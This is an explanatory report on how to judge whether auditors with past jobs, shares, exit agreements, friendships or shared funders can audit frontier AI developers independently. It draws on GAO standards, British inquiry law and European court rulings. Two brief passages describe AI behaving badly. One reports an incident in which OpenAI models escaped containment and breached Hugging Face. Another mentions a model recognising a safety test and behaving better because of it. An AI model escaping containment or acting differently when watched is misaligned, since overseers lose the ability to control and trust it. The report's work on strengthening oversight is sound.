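# Independence of Audit Teams with Prior Ties to the Institution They Audit

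## What an independent audit is, and why prior ties matter

An audit examines the claims or conduct of an institution, called the auditee, against stated criteria and produces a report that other people rely on. Shareholders rely on audits of company accounts, and legislatures rely on audits of public programmes. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have recently begun to allow similar examinations. An audit is independent if the auditee has no power over the auditor's judgement and an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that it does.

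Many auditors have links to the institution they audit. Some used to work there, and others have written papers with its staff, depend on grants from the same funders, or hope to be hired again next year. Any such link between a team member and the auditee, past or current, is a prior tie. A prior tie leaves readers unsure whether the team distorted its findings, though it does not prove that anyone did. The report itself cannot easily settle this doubt, because readers see the conclusions but seldom the many small decisions behind them.

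### The three parties

ICAEW, a British body of chartered accountants, lists three parties to an engagement under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, in its guidance *three party relationship*. The responsible party answers for the matter under examination, the practitioner examines it, and the users receive the report. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, according to ICAEW's *The five elements*. Otherwise, the practitioner is only giving private advice.

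Users need an auditor because they cannot check the auditee's claims themselves, and the auditee gains from a good verdict. Suppose an AI developer states that no employee can copy its most valuable model without a second person's approval. A customer must rely on an auditor to check this, and the auditor's confirmation is useful only if the auditor would have reported a missing control. If the developer can pay, charm or frighten the auditor out of an adverse finding, the customer will read the same clean report whether or not the control exists, and will learn nothing beyond the developer's own claim. Users must also have confidence in the auditor's work. The IAASB (2021), which sets international auditing standards, holds that an external audit cannot fulfil its objective without that confidence.

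The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes *Government Auditing Standards*, the standards that American government auditors follow, known as the Yellow Book. *Government Auditing Standards* distinguishes the engaging party, who requests the work, from the responsible party, whose conduct is in question. When a legislature orders an audit of an executive agency, the auditors must be independent of the agency, but the rule does not govern their relationship with the legislature. When an auditee hires its own auditor, the client is also the party with the most to lose from the report.

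### Audits, inquiries, evaluations and internal reviews

An audit uses criteria that exist before the work begins, such as a law, an accounting framework or a company's published safety policy. A fact-finding inquiry tries to establish what happened in a particular event, often without fixed criteria. GAO distinguishes the two when it describes federal inspectors general as conducting both "engagements and investigations". CNBC (2026) reported on one such inquiry, in which OpenAI enlisted two employees of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and a contractor to help explain how its models had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Investigators choose which questions to pursue, whom to interview and how far back to trace the causes. Their findings therefore depend more on judgement than an auditor's, which readers can at least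 check against the criteria, and this is a reason to hold investigators to a stricter standard of independence.

A model evaluation is usually narrower than an audit. Evaluators give an AI system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to learn what it can do or to find bad behaviour, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. This measures the model, but does not show whether the developer guards it against theft, how staff use it before release, or who can overrule a safety objection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an audit of a developer more broadly, as third parties verifying the company's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance and places the best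 current practice in AI at the lowest. At the lower levels, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, so the proposal is partly the field's own view of what it should become.

The same organisation may do all of this work. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR tests models, investigates incidents, and published a risk assessment in 2026 that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers therefore can't tell from METR's name alone which kind of work a document describes.

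Internal and third-party reviews differ in who receives the report. GAO defines an internal audit organisation as one that is accountable to the auditee's senior management and governing body and does not generally report to outsiders, while an external one issues reports to third parties. GAO applies its independence standard to both, and an internal auditor can be independent of the department under review. But this gives a regulator or customer little assurance, because the department and the auditor answer to the same management. Brundage and colleagues describe companies in this position as "checking their own homework". Moving the work to an outside body solves this problem, but the outside auditors may still be former employees of the institution they audit.

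### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

GAO divides independence into independence of mind and independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind when they work "without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment". They have independence in appearance when no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that their integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism had been compromised. GAO issued the current revision of the Yellow Book in February 2024, and it applies to performance audits (examinations of how well a programme works) that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The main changes listed in *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) concern the management of audit quality, not independence.

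The word "appearance" is slightly misleading, because the test depends on what an informed third party would conclude rather than on what the public happens to know. GAO's *Independence*, a web text of the standard, describes the third party as a hypothetical person with the skill and experience to assess the auditor's judgements. That person weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know, including any safeguards, which are measures that remove a threat to independence or reduce it to an acceptable level. An auditor with a secret job offer from the auditee therefore fails the test even if nobody outside has noticed. If a newspaper attacks an auditor over a student internship twenty years ago, the auditor may well still pass.

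An auditor can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or the reverse. A former engineer who still holds shares in the company she audits may write a severe and accurate report, but a reasonable outsider who knew about the shares would not have counted on her to do so. Another auditor, with no link to the company, may soften a finding because he admires its founders, and nothing in his circumstances would reveal the bias. GAO treats a threat as unacceptable if it could damage either kind of independence.

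An official who appoints an audit team can check records of jobs, shareholdings and joint publications, but cannot examine an auditor's state of mind. Rules about prior ties therefore deal mostly with circumstances, and a person they exclude need not take it as an accusation of dishonesty. The dates of a tie also matter, because GAO expects auditors to be independent, with limited exceptions, both during the audit and throughout the period being audited. Someone who left a company in 2024 is therefore worse placed to audit its conduct in 2023 than its conduct in 2026.

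Independence is easy to confuse with impartiality, objectivity and competence. It concerns the auditor's relations with the auditee and interest in the outcome. *Updating Government Auditing Standards* (GAO, 2024) gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme for small businesses. He should not audit that programme, however fair-minded he is. Impartiality is an attitude that favours no side. A campaigner who wants every AI company closed may have no tie to any of them, but she is not impartial about them. GAO's usage of the two terms overlaps, because the Yellow Book lists bias from strong convictions as a threat to independence. Objectivity is broader, and GAO includes in it independence, impartiality, intellectual honesty and freedom from conflicts of interest. An auditor with neither a tie nor a grudge is still not objective if he makes up his mind after the first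 interview and then ignores server logs that contradict his conclusion. Competence is the ability to do the work. A retired judge who has never met anyone from the AI industry could pass every test of independence and still not notice that a model had recognised a safety test and behaved better because of it.

### Why the qualified people have ties

It is hard for an audit team to be both competent and independent, because people learn how an institution works mostly by working in it or alongside it. A former employee knows which records exist, which team actually made a decision, and which reassuring phrases hide shortcuts. An appointing body that excludes everyone with this knowledge may get a team that is independent but easy to fool. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that auditors need expertise, and that this probably means "their paths,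 their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess. He had worked in nuclear safety before he worked on AI evaluations for the British government.

The third-party evaluators of frontier AI, the outside organisations that test developers' models or review their safety practices, are mostly small nonprofits. METR studies what models can do without human help, SecureBio tests their biological capabilities, and Redwood Research works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Some evaluators are companies, including the startup Vals AI and, recently, the consulting firm Accenture. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. By CNBC's count, METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 and Vals AI had about 30, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens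 of billions of dollars. METR has announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, but this is still less than one per cent of what the leading developers have raised. METR does not regard money as its main constraint. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it cannot find enough researchers, Business Standard reported, although it advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

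Barnes had worked at DeepMind and spent three years at OpenAI. She left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. By her own account she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so having worked for a developer does not necessarily make an auditor friendly to it. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that recruits from the developers may still own equity they cannot yet sell, and that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation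 at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can evaluate models too. But the developers also recruit from these groups. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for AI companies, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary in those fields. He suggests that access may tempt them even more than pay, since outsiders cannot study the newest systems closely.

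### Three questions inside one word

A developer that calls its evaluator independent may mean that the evaluator's staff have no links to the company, that the evaluator does not need the company's money or goodwill, or that the company cannot control what the evaluator examines and publishes. These are separate claims, and each requires different evidence.

Auditors' personal ties to an institution can include former jobs, shares, friendships, joint papers and hopes of a post there. METR, for example, has disclosed close personal relationships. NPR reported that METR has also recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". With this policy, METR effectively admits that it cannot staff its projects entirely with people who have no such ties.

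An audit organisation may depend on the institution it audits even if none of its staff has ever met anyone who works there. METR's funding comes mainly from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it does receive free computing credits and access to unreleased models, and it has acknowledged that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Refusing fees therefore removes only some of this dependence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the remaining worry to CNBC as an auditor's fear after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

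The terms of engagement set an audit's scope, access, payment, confidentiality and publication rights, and they can undermine an audit even when the team has no ties to the institution. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, NPR reported. According to the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Publication rights vary even among reviewers of the same company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR the right to publish assessments of the developer without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. SecureBio and others that carry out narrower reviews for Anthropic need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers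 employee-level access*.

Independence in one respect does not make up for a lack of it in another. METR's right to publish at Anthropic is a strong term, but it does not remove the friendships or the free computing credits. An Accenture consultant might have no personal link to Anthropic, but the firm evaluates Anthropic's models while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. NPR found no mention of that conflict in either company's press release.

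## How to list and classify a team's ties

An appointing body needs a list of its candidates' ties before it can decide which ties matter. The Yellow Book gives a procedure for making that list and acting on it. GAO wrote the procedure for government auditors, but it also suits audits of AI developers because it starts from each auditor's circumstances rather than a fixed list of forbidden jobs.

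### The Yellow Book's procedure

Auditors begin by identifying threats, which are circumstances that could impair their independence, even if they haven't done so. GAO has them look at the individual auditor, the team and the whole audit organisation, because a check at one level can miss a threat at another. For example, an evaluator may own no shares in a developer but work for a firm that earns half its income from that developer. GAO also treats offices and affiliates under common control as one organisation. Under that rule, Accenture could not dismiss its conflict of interest over Anthropic on the grounds that separate departments evaluate Anthropic's models and promote its tools.

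Next, the auditors evaluate each threat alone and then all of them together, since small threats can add up. Suppose all five members of a team depend on grants from a foundation that has invested in the auditee. None of them can criticise the auditee without some risk to their own funding. If only one member had such a grant, the other four could overrule that member's timid conclusion. GAO asks auditors to weigh both qualitative and quantitative factors but provides no scores, so auditors must still judge what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude.

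If a threat is too serious to accept, the auditors look for a safeguard. GAO's examples include taking the person off the team, asking an auditor from outside the team to review the work, and having another organisation redo part of it. The auditors must then document the threat and the safeguard. GAO does not require them to document threats they considered acceptable from the start. An appointing body would do better to record those as well, because outsiders may disagree about which ties are harmless and need a written record to check the auditors' judgement.

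If no safeguard works, the auditors should decline the job or stop work already begun. When the threat comes from one person, replacing that person may be enough. GAO makes an exception for government auditors who are legally required to proceed, but expects them to disclose the threat in their report's statement of compliance. The exception does not apply to private evaluators, because they can always refuse a job.

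Auditors must repeat the evaluation when the facts change, for example when someone new joins the team halfway through. At GAO itself, analysts and auditors attest to their independence every two weeks. If auditors learn of a threat after publication, and knowing about it earlier would have changed the report, they must tell everyone who received the report, remove it from their website and post a notice of the removal. They then decide whether to do more work and reissue the report. Few AI evaluators have any such duty, but an appointing body can write one into the terms of engagement.

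### The seven categories of threat

The 2024 Yellow Book sorts threats into seven categories, the same seven as in the previous edition.

A self-interest threat arises when "a financial or other interest" could inappropriately influence an auditor's judgement or behaviour. GAO's examples include an auditor who owns part of the auditee, one negotiating for a job there, and an audit organisation that depends too heavily on the auditee's fees. Another example is an auditor who discovers a significant error in their own earlier work for the auditee, because reporting it would embarrass them.

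A self-review threat arises when auditors judge the results of their own earlier work. GAO's definition refers to nonaudit services, meaning work for the auditee other than auditing it, but its examples include a team member who recently worked for the auditee and had significant influence over the subject of the audit. METR states on its website that it prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models, and that many developers have adopted policies built on this idea. If METR audited whether such a policy was sound, it would partly be judging its own work. The threat would be smaller if METR only checked whether a developer had followed the policy.

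GAO describes a bias threat as the risk that political, ideological, social or other convictions will lead an auditor to take a position that is not objective. A familiarity threat is the same risk arising from a relationship with the auditee's managers or staff, such as a close or long one. Familiarity threats also include gifts that are not trivial, and cases where a former member of the audit team has recently gone to work for the auditee and the remaining auditors must question their old colleague.

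Undue influence means pressure from outside the audit organisation. The auditee might narrow the scope, threaten to replace the auditor over a disagreement, or unreasonably restrict the time for the work. The four days that SecureBio got to evaluate Astra might belong in this category, even if SecureBio's staff had no personal ties to OpenAI.

A management participation threat arises when auditors perform the functions of the auditee's managers, or recently were its managers. GAO's examples include serving as a voting board member and writing management's plan to correct the faults the audit found. According to GAO, no safeguard can make it acceptable for auditors to take on management responsibilities. This threat can arise for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. An embedded evaluator who reads internal logs and reports on them to outsiders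 is still auditing. But if the developer starts to require her approval before it releases a model, she becomes part of the controls she is supposed to examine.

Structural threats come from an audit organisation's place within government, for instance when auditors report to the officials whose work they audit. This category seldom applies to private evaluators, but a developer's internal audit team is in a similar position to auditors within government.

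### An inventory for one team member

One tie can create several threats, so it is easier to list the ties first and classify them afterwards. The table is an inventory that an appointing body could ask each candidate to complete. It follows GAO's categories but adds some items missing from GAO's examples, such as exit agreements.

| Tie to list | Threats it can raise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past jobs at the auditee, with dates, titles and projects | Self-review, familiarity; management participation for former senior managers | Employment letters, organisation charts, authorship of internal documents |
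| Shares in the auditee, and options (rights to buy shares later at a set price) | Self-interest | Equity statements, vesting schedules, proof of sale |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements | Undue influence, self-interest | The signed text and any signed release |
| Household members and close relatives at the auditee | Familiarity; self-interest if the household owns shares | A signed declaration that gives the relative's role and holdings |
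| Close friends, co-authors and former teammates at the auditee | Familiarity | Publication lists, answers to specific questions about contact |
| Funders that the candidate or employer shares with the auditee | Self-interest, undue influence | Grant records, published accounts, donor lists |
| Earlier advice to the auditee | Self-review; management participation if the candidate made its decisions | Contracts, reports, written recommendations |
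| Hopes of a future job at the auditee | Self-interest | Applications, interview dates, messages from recruiters |

Candidates for the audit team can report most of their ties themselves, but the auditee holds the employment and equity records and should confirm what they report. The form used to list these ties also needs a second part for the audit organisation, which may have its own funders and contracts.

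GAO treats a close family member as a familiarity threat if that person is a senior manager of the auditee, or an employee with significant influence over the subject of the audit. In an audit of a developer's safety tests, an auditor's brother would therefore matter if he ran those tests, but probably not if he worked in the developer's canteen.

Shared funders are harder to identify. METR refuses money from AI company employees, which rules out the most direct funding tie, but a foundation that funds it could still hold a large investment in a developer. An appointing body would have to check the foundation's accounts to find out.

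Earlier advice is common because the same few evaluators work repeatedly with the same developers. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments with gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's response, and a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. GAO treats advice given during an audit as routine, so neither publication would disqualify METR from a later audit. Self-review becomes a concern when an evaluator designs the test or control that it will later examine. Repeated reviews can also create a long association with the auditee, which GAO lists as a familiarity threat.

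A prospective team member's hope of a future job at the institution is the hardest tie to document. GAO mentions only employment negotiations, but someone can want a job for years without negotiating. Audit organizations can at least ask on a form whether the person has applied, interviewed or spoken to a recruiter there in the past two years. A false answer would then be a provable breach.

### Shares that the holder cannot sell

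Shares in a private company have no public market, so former employees may be able to sell only when the company arranges it. Barnes, METR's chief executive, wrote in an online discussion in 2024 that she had only intermittent opportunities to sell her OpenAI equity, and that OpenAI did not let her donate it or give it to another employee. In September 2021, while she still worked there, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of any OpenAI equity. She sold all of it in 2023 to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and wrote that she would have sold sooner if she could have.

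This history explains why a conscientious person may hold such shares for some time after leaving. But being unable to sell does not reduce the self-interest threat, because the holder still gains or loses as the company's value changes. It may also add a threat of undue influence, since the company decides when the holder can next sell. GAO's exception for financial interests covers only certain pension plans, and only if the auditor has no control over how they are managed.

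A pledge to donate equity reduces the threat to independence but doesn't remove it. If Barnes's equity had been worth $1 million, she would have kept $200,000 for herself, and the other $800,000 would still have gone to causes she presumably cared about. An inventory should therefore record how much the shares are worth to the holder, what she has promised to do with them, and when she can next sell them.

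Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) has a simpler rule. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation, with no stated exception for shares the person cannot sell. Such an exception would be hard to defend because it would exempt people who still had money at stake.

### Exit agreements and confidentiality

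A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise someone, such as a former employer. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff prohibited them from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke it could lose all their vested equity, meaning the equity they had already earned. An auditor under such terms would risk her own money by publishing an adverse report, and the auditee would have legal leverage over what she wrote.

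Barnes signed this agreement when she left. She recalled that the possible financial penalties never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers later told her it was unlikely to be enforceable. She still thought signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see that she kept her agreements and trust her with confidential information. So even a clause that courts probably wouldn't enforce can restrain evaluators, who need that trust more than most former employees do.

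OpenAI later told her by email that it would release her from the non-disparagement clause. She thought the email's legal status was unclear because the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. An appointing body should therefore ask for a signed release rather than accept an informal assurance.

The secrecy clause makes these agreements hard to discover. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, listed former employees whom the agreement might still bind, including at least 12 who worked on AI policy and 6 who worked on safety evaluations. The post later dropped three people who said they had never signed, and Barnes, who said she had been released. In the comments, one former employee said that OpenAI had released them from the promise not to criticise it but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, and that they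 had to ask the company for permission to mention it. Piper commented that she was quite confident OpenAI had withdrawn most of the agreements, though people who had signed before 2019 often had to ask, and mutual agreements were an exception. A commenter on another post, *OpenAI Fallout*, had pointed out that anyone still under the agreement could not say so. If a candidate leaves this part of the form blank, the appointing body can't tell whether she has nothing to declare or has promised to keep an agreement secret. The auditee can prevent this by waiving any such agreement, in writing, for the whole team.

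People in the same discussion disagreed about whether such a clause disqualifies someone from evaluating AI companies. One commenter, who disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI, argued that the clause adds little because leading evaluators already avoid criticising companies in public so as not to seem partisan. The commenter later conceded having put this too strongly. Others replied that outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator's silence reflects an obligation or a real opinion. The second argument is more convincing for auditors, who must be free to write an adverse finding in the report even if they don't share opinions on social media.

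Confidentiality agreements are more common and last longer. Barnes listed them first among the forces that discourage people from criticising AI companies, before informal ones such as companies becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. A former employee may remember an important decision that nobody recorded but be unable to use that knowledge unless the auditee releases her from confidentiality.

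Each new evaluation can add obligations. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI developers. They may mention specific results, such as one company's model performing better than another's, but should leave sweeping comparisons to METR's official communications. The policy helps METR keep the companies' trust, but it also means that an evaluator might know from her work at one developer that another's excuse is false and be unable to say so. The inventory should therefore include confidentiality agreements with the auditee's competitors.

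### Friends and shared convictions

GAO's definition of familiarity is broad enough to include friendship, but its examples mention only family, gifts, former team members and long association. Other organisations leave friendship out altogether. Apollo's published norms on conflicts cover money and misrepresentation, not personal relationships. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. However, its *Editorial standards and ethics* limits disclosures to romantic or financial relationships and states that "a friendship, for instance, will not be disclosed".

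A close friendship can influence an auditor more than a modest shareholding, particularly if the friend would lose a job over the findings. But friendship has no clear boundary, and in a field this small almost everyone would have friends to declare, so a form that asks "Do you have friends at the company?" will produce either a useless list or none at all. Specific questions work better, such as whether the candidate has lived with anyone at the auditee, gone on holiday with them or lent them money, and whether any of them had a part in the conduct under audit. Joint papers are easier to find but show much less, since two people on a paper with forty authors may never have spoken.

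Shared convictions belong under bias. Most people qualified to audit AI developers hold strong views about the technology. METR says on its website, as part of its mission, that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Several developers have given similar warnings, so auditors and the company they audit may already agree about the danger. Such convictions could make auditors harsh towards a company they consider reckless, or lenient towards one they think is safer than its rivals.

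GAO accepts that auditors have opinions, but is concerned about preconceptions strong enough to affect their objectivity. Preconceptions about the question the audit must answer are the most likely to do so. Someone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous can still check whether a developer tested its model as it promised, but someone who has already written that this developer has the best safety policy in the industry is badly placed to judge that policy. A candidate's articles, talks, donations and memberships would usually reveal such a view. The appointing body should also compare answers across the team, because five people with the same outlook may all overlook the same question.

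### Ties that bias a person against the auditee

Disclosure forms usually cover ties that could make an auditor lenient, but a candidate may also have ties that give her a reason to want a damaging report. She might own shares in a competing developer, work for one, or have left the auditee after a dispute. GAO's definitions cover these cases, although its examples of financial interests concern the auditee itself and none of its examples of bias mentions a grudge. A stake in a rival is a financial interest that could influence the auditor's judgement, and GAO's examples of bias include loyalty to a particular group or entity. Transformer's policy also covers ties to rivals. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may write about its competitors but must disclose the conflict.

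An unfairly harsh report harms the people who rely on it. A customer may abandon a safe product, or a regulator may spend months on a fault that does not exist. Even if a report is accurate, the auditee can use the auditor's history to discredit it.

The inventory should cover shares in competitors, jobs at competitors, and how each past job ended. Evidence of a bitter departure could include a dismissal letter, a lawsuit, a dispute over equity or angry public posts. A candidate who is suing the auditee for money has a direct interest in showing that it behaved badly. Principled criticism does not create the same interest. Barnes has written that AI companies should not have non-disparagement provisions at all, but that alone does not show that she would distort a finding about OpenAI.

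Opposite biases do not cancel out. An auditor who resents her former managers and still owns shares in their company may be harsh about the managers' conduct but silent about a fault that would lower the share price. Pairing a loyal former employee with a hostile one has the same weakness, since the two may bargain over which findings to include.

### Which ties weigh most

Suppose two people apply to audit how a developer protects its models from theft. One designed the developer's access controls, led its security team until last spring, and holds options that would gain value if the company went public. The other wrote payroll software there in 2019 and sold his shares when he left. Both would answer yes to "Have you ever worked for the auditee?", but only the first has much to lose from an adverse finding.

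GAO's examples reflect this difference. They include people who "recently" worked for the auditee, were senior managers, or could exert significant influence over the subject of the audit. Recency matters because someone who has just left probably took part in the practices under audit, knows the people she would interview, and may still hope to go back. These ties weaken at different speeds, so a cooling-off period, a fixed gap between the job and the audit, is only a rough measure. GAO warns that designing a system can threaten an auditor's independence for many years if the system stays in use, so the security chief's access controls might outlast any cooling-off period.

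Seniority matters because managers answer for other people's decisions as well as their own, so more of the possible findings would reflect on them. GAO also considers the person's role on the audit team. A lead auditor can overrule a junior analyst who has a tie, but few people on the team can correct the lead auditor.

A tie also matters more the closer it is to the subject of the audit. A researcher who wrote a paper with the developer's staff on how models store facts has little reason to be lenient when auditing the developer's locks and passwords. She would have more reason if the audit covered safety claims based on that paper. A financial tie matters most when the report could still change how much money the person has. The payroll programmer keeps the salary he earned whatever the auditors find, but the security chief's stock options may gain or lose value because of the report.

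Barnes's ties to OpenAI have weakened on most of these measures. She left in 2022 and has no equity, and OpenAI has said it released her from her promise not to criticise it. In an audit of OpenAI's conduct in 2026, the main ties left to examine would be her remaining confidentiality duties, her friendships there and METR's own dealings with the company. An audit of its conduct in 2021 would be much harder for her to lead, because she worked there then and might have to judge decisions she or her colleagues had made.

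## How public law decides when a tie disqualifies an investigator

Recency, seniority and closeness to the subject help an appointing body weigh a tie, but it must still decide whether to accept the candidate. Governments, courts and international bodies have made rules for that decision, mostly for investigations of deaths, disasters and official misconduct. No AI developer has to follow these rules when it chooses an auditor, but they are worth studying because people have applied them to real investigators, disputed the results and sometimes changed the rules afterwards.

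The rules are easiest to compare when each is applied to the same person. Suppose an engineer left an institution eighteen months ago after working there for four years. She owns no shares in it but still has dinner with two former colleagues. She wants to join a team investigating something that happened there three months ago.

### British public inquiries

In the United Kingdom, a minister can set up a public inquiry into events that have caused public concern. Under section 9 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the minister must not appoint anyone who appears to have a direct interest in the matter or "a close association with an interested party". The minister may make an exception if the appointment "could not reasonably be regarded as affecting the impartiality of the inquiry panel".

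The government's notes to the Act, *Constitution of Inquiry* (2005), explain both terms. People have an interest in events that touch on something they care about personally or professionally, and the interest is direct if their concern is particularly strong. A close association depends on a person's links rather than their concerns. The notes give the example of a panel member whose ties to a witness might lead them to misjudge the weight of that witness's evidence. According to the notes, section 9 does not prevent a minister from appointing people with expertise.

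The engineer's former employer would be an interested party, so the minister would first have to decide whether her association with it is still close. It probably is, especially if either of her friends is likely to give evidence. The minister would then consider the exception, which might apply if the inquiry concerned a department the engineer never dealt with, but would be very unlikely to apply if it concerned her old team. Section 9 sets no time limit after which a former job stops mattering, so two ministers could both read the law correctly and reach different decisions about her.

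Section 9 also requires the engineer to tell the minister, before her appointment, about anything that could affect her eligibility. If she learns during the inquiry that one of her friends approved the decision under investigation, she must report that too. But the minister still decides who sits on the panel, even when the inquiry concerns the minister's own department. The law reform charity JUSTICE, in *When Things Go Wrong*, criticises this as a "tap on the shoulder" system. It points out that impartiality is the Act's only criterion for choosing panel members, and that ministers must consult someone else only when appointing a serving judge.

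Anyone who believes that a public decision-maker is biased can also go to court. English judges use a test from *Porter v Magill* (2001), a House of Lords case about an auditor. John Magill audited the accounts of Westminster City Council, whose ruling party had adopted a policy of selling council homes in marginal wards. He concluded that the council's leader, Dame Shirley Porter, had committed wilful misconduct and should repay £31 million. She argued that he had shown bias by holding a press conference during his investigation. As Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* recounts, Lord Hope asked whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" who had considered the facts would see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". The judges decided that such an observer would not, and Magill's findings stood.

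This test resembles the Yellow Book's reasonable third party test, but judges have described the observer in more detail. The New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008) reports that the House of Lords, in the 2008 case *Helow*, described someone "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious". The court may read a statement from the judge accused of bias about what he knew, and need not take it at face value, but nobody may cross-examine him on it.

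The *Lawal* case is closer to the engineer's position because it concerned former colleagues. Some barristers who argued cases in Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal also sat there as part-time judges, alongside lay members. According to the Law Gazette, the House of Lords held in 2003 that an observer might see a real possibility of subconscious bias if a lay member heard arguments from a barrister who had once sat beside him as a judge. Nobody had to show that any lay member had favoured anyone. The engineer worked with her colleagues for four years, presumably more closely than a lay member works with a part-time judge, so a court would probably not let her assess their evidence.

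She might still survive a challenge if none of her old colleagues were involved. In court, the challenger has to show that an observer would see a real possibility of bias, but under section 9 a close association excludes her unless the exception applies. The Act's wording is therefore stricter on candidates with ties, although the minister who applies it may be more lenient than a judge.

### Investigations of deaths in Europe

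Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. Since 1995, the European Court of Human Rights has held that the article also requires states to conduct effective investigations into killings by their own agents, as *Strasbourg's U-Turn on Independence as Part of an Effective Investigation* (2015) explains. Investigators must be independent of the people who may be responsible. This is difficult for police forces and armies because they often employ the nearest qualified investigators.

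In *Ramsahai and Others v. the Netherlands* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Netherlands had violated Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because direct colleagues of the police officers involved in a fatal shooting had carried out important parts of the investigation. An Amsterdam officer had shot and killed a young man, Moravia Ramsahai. A separate national department was supposed to investigate, but it took over only after some fifteen hours. Until then, officers from the shooter's own force examined the scene and looked for witnesses.

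The timing matters because the European Court of Human Rights, in *Ramsahai and Others v. the Netherlands*, says an effective investigation requires the authorities to take reasonable steps to secure the evidence. They need not identify the culprit, but they must not ruin the chance of doing so. An independent team that arrives on the second day can question witnesses again, but it cannot recover a trace that the first officers failed to collect. In an AI company, the same problem would arise if the engineers who ran a failed system also chose which logs to keep for the outside investigators.

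The judges in *Case of Ramsahai and Others v. the Netherlands* agreed that independence was necessary but disagreed about which ties had destroyed it. The prosecutor who supervised the case worked closely with the same police force, and Jočienė and Popović argued that this should also have counted against the investigation. The majority accepted that such closeness can cause problems but did not find a violation on that ground. Another judge, Thomassen (2007), thought there had been no violation of the duty to investigate at all.

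In *Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v. Turkey* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether the law must guarantee investigators' independence even if they do their work properly. A Turkish conscript, Cihan Tunç, had died of a gunshot wound while on duty. A military prosecutor investigated and closed the case, and a military court reviewed that decision. The rules for that court did not make all its members independent of the army. A chamber of seven European Court judges found a violation, but some of them dissented. In an opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the dissenters argued that weak rules alone do not prove that an investigation lacked independence, and that a lack of impartiality must show in what the investigators did. They cited an earlier Romanian case in which the European Court had accepted a prosecutor's investigation because of how he conducted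 it, although the law did not guarantee his independence from the military.

The dissenters' approach largely prevailed when the Grand Chamber, the European Court of Human Rights' largest panel, reheard the case and found no violation (*Case of Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v. Turkey*, 2015). The majority examined the investigation as a whole and held that Article 2 requires sufficient independence in practice, not absolute independence. Five judges, Spielmann, Karakaş and colleagues (2015), disagreed with the result. The title of the 2015 commentary describes the change as a "U-turn".

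Our engineer would do better under these two judgments than under section 9. Unlike the Amsterdam officers, she no longer works beside the people she would investigate or answers to their superiors. After *Tunç*, the court would also consider how she conducted the investigation. If she questioned her friends as thoroughly as everyone else and followed the obvious leads, her old job might not matter.

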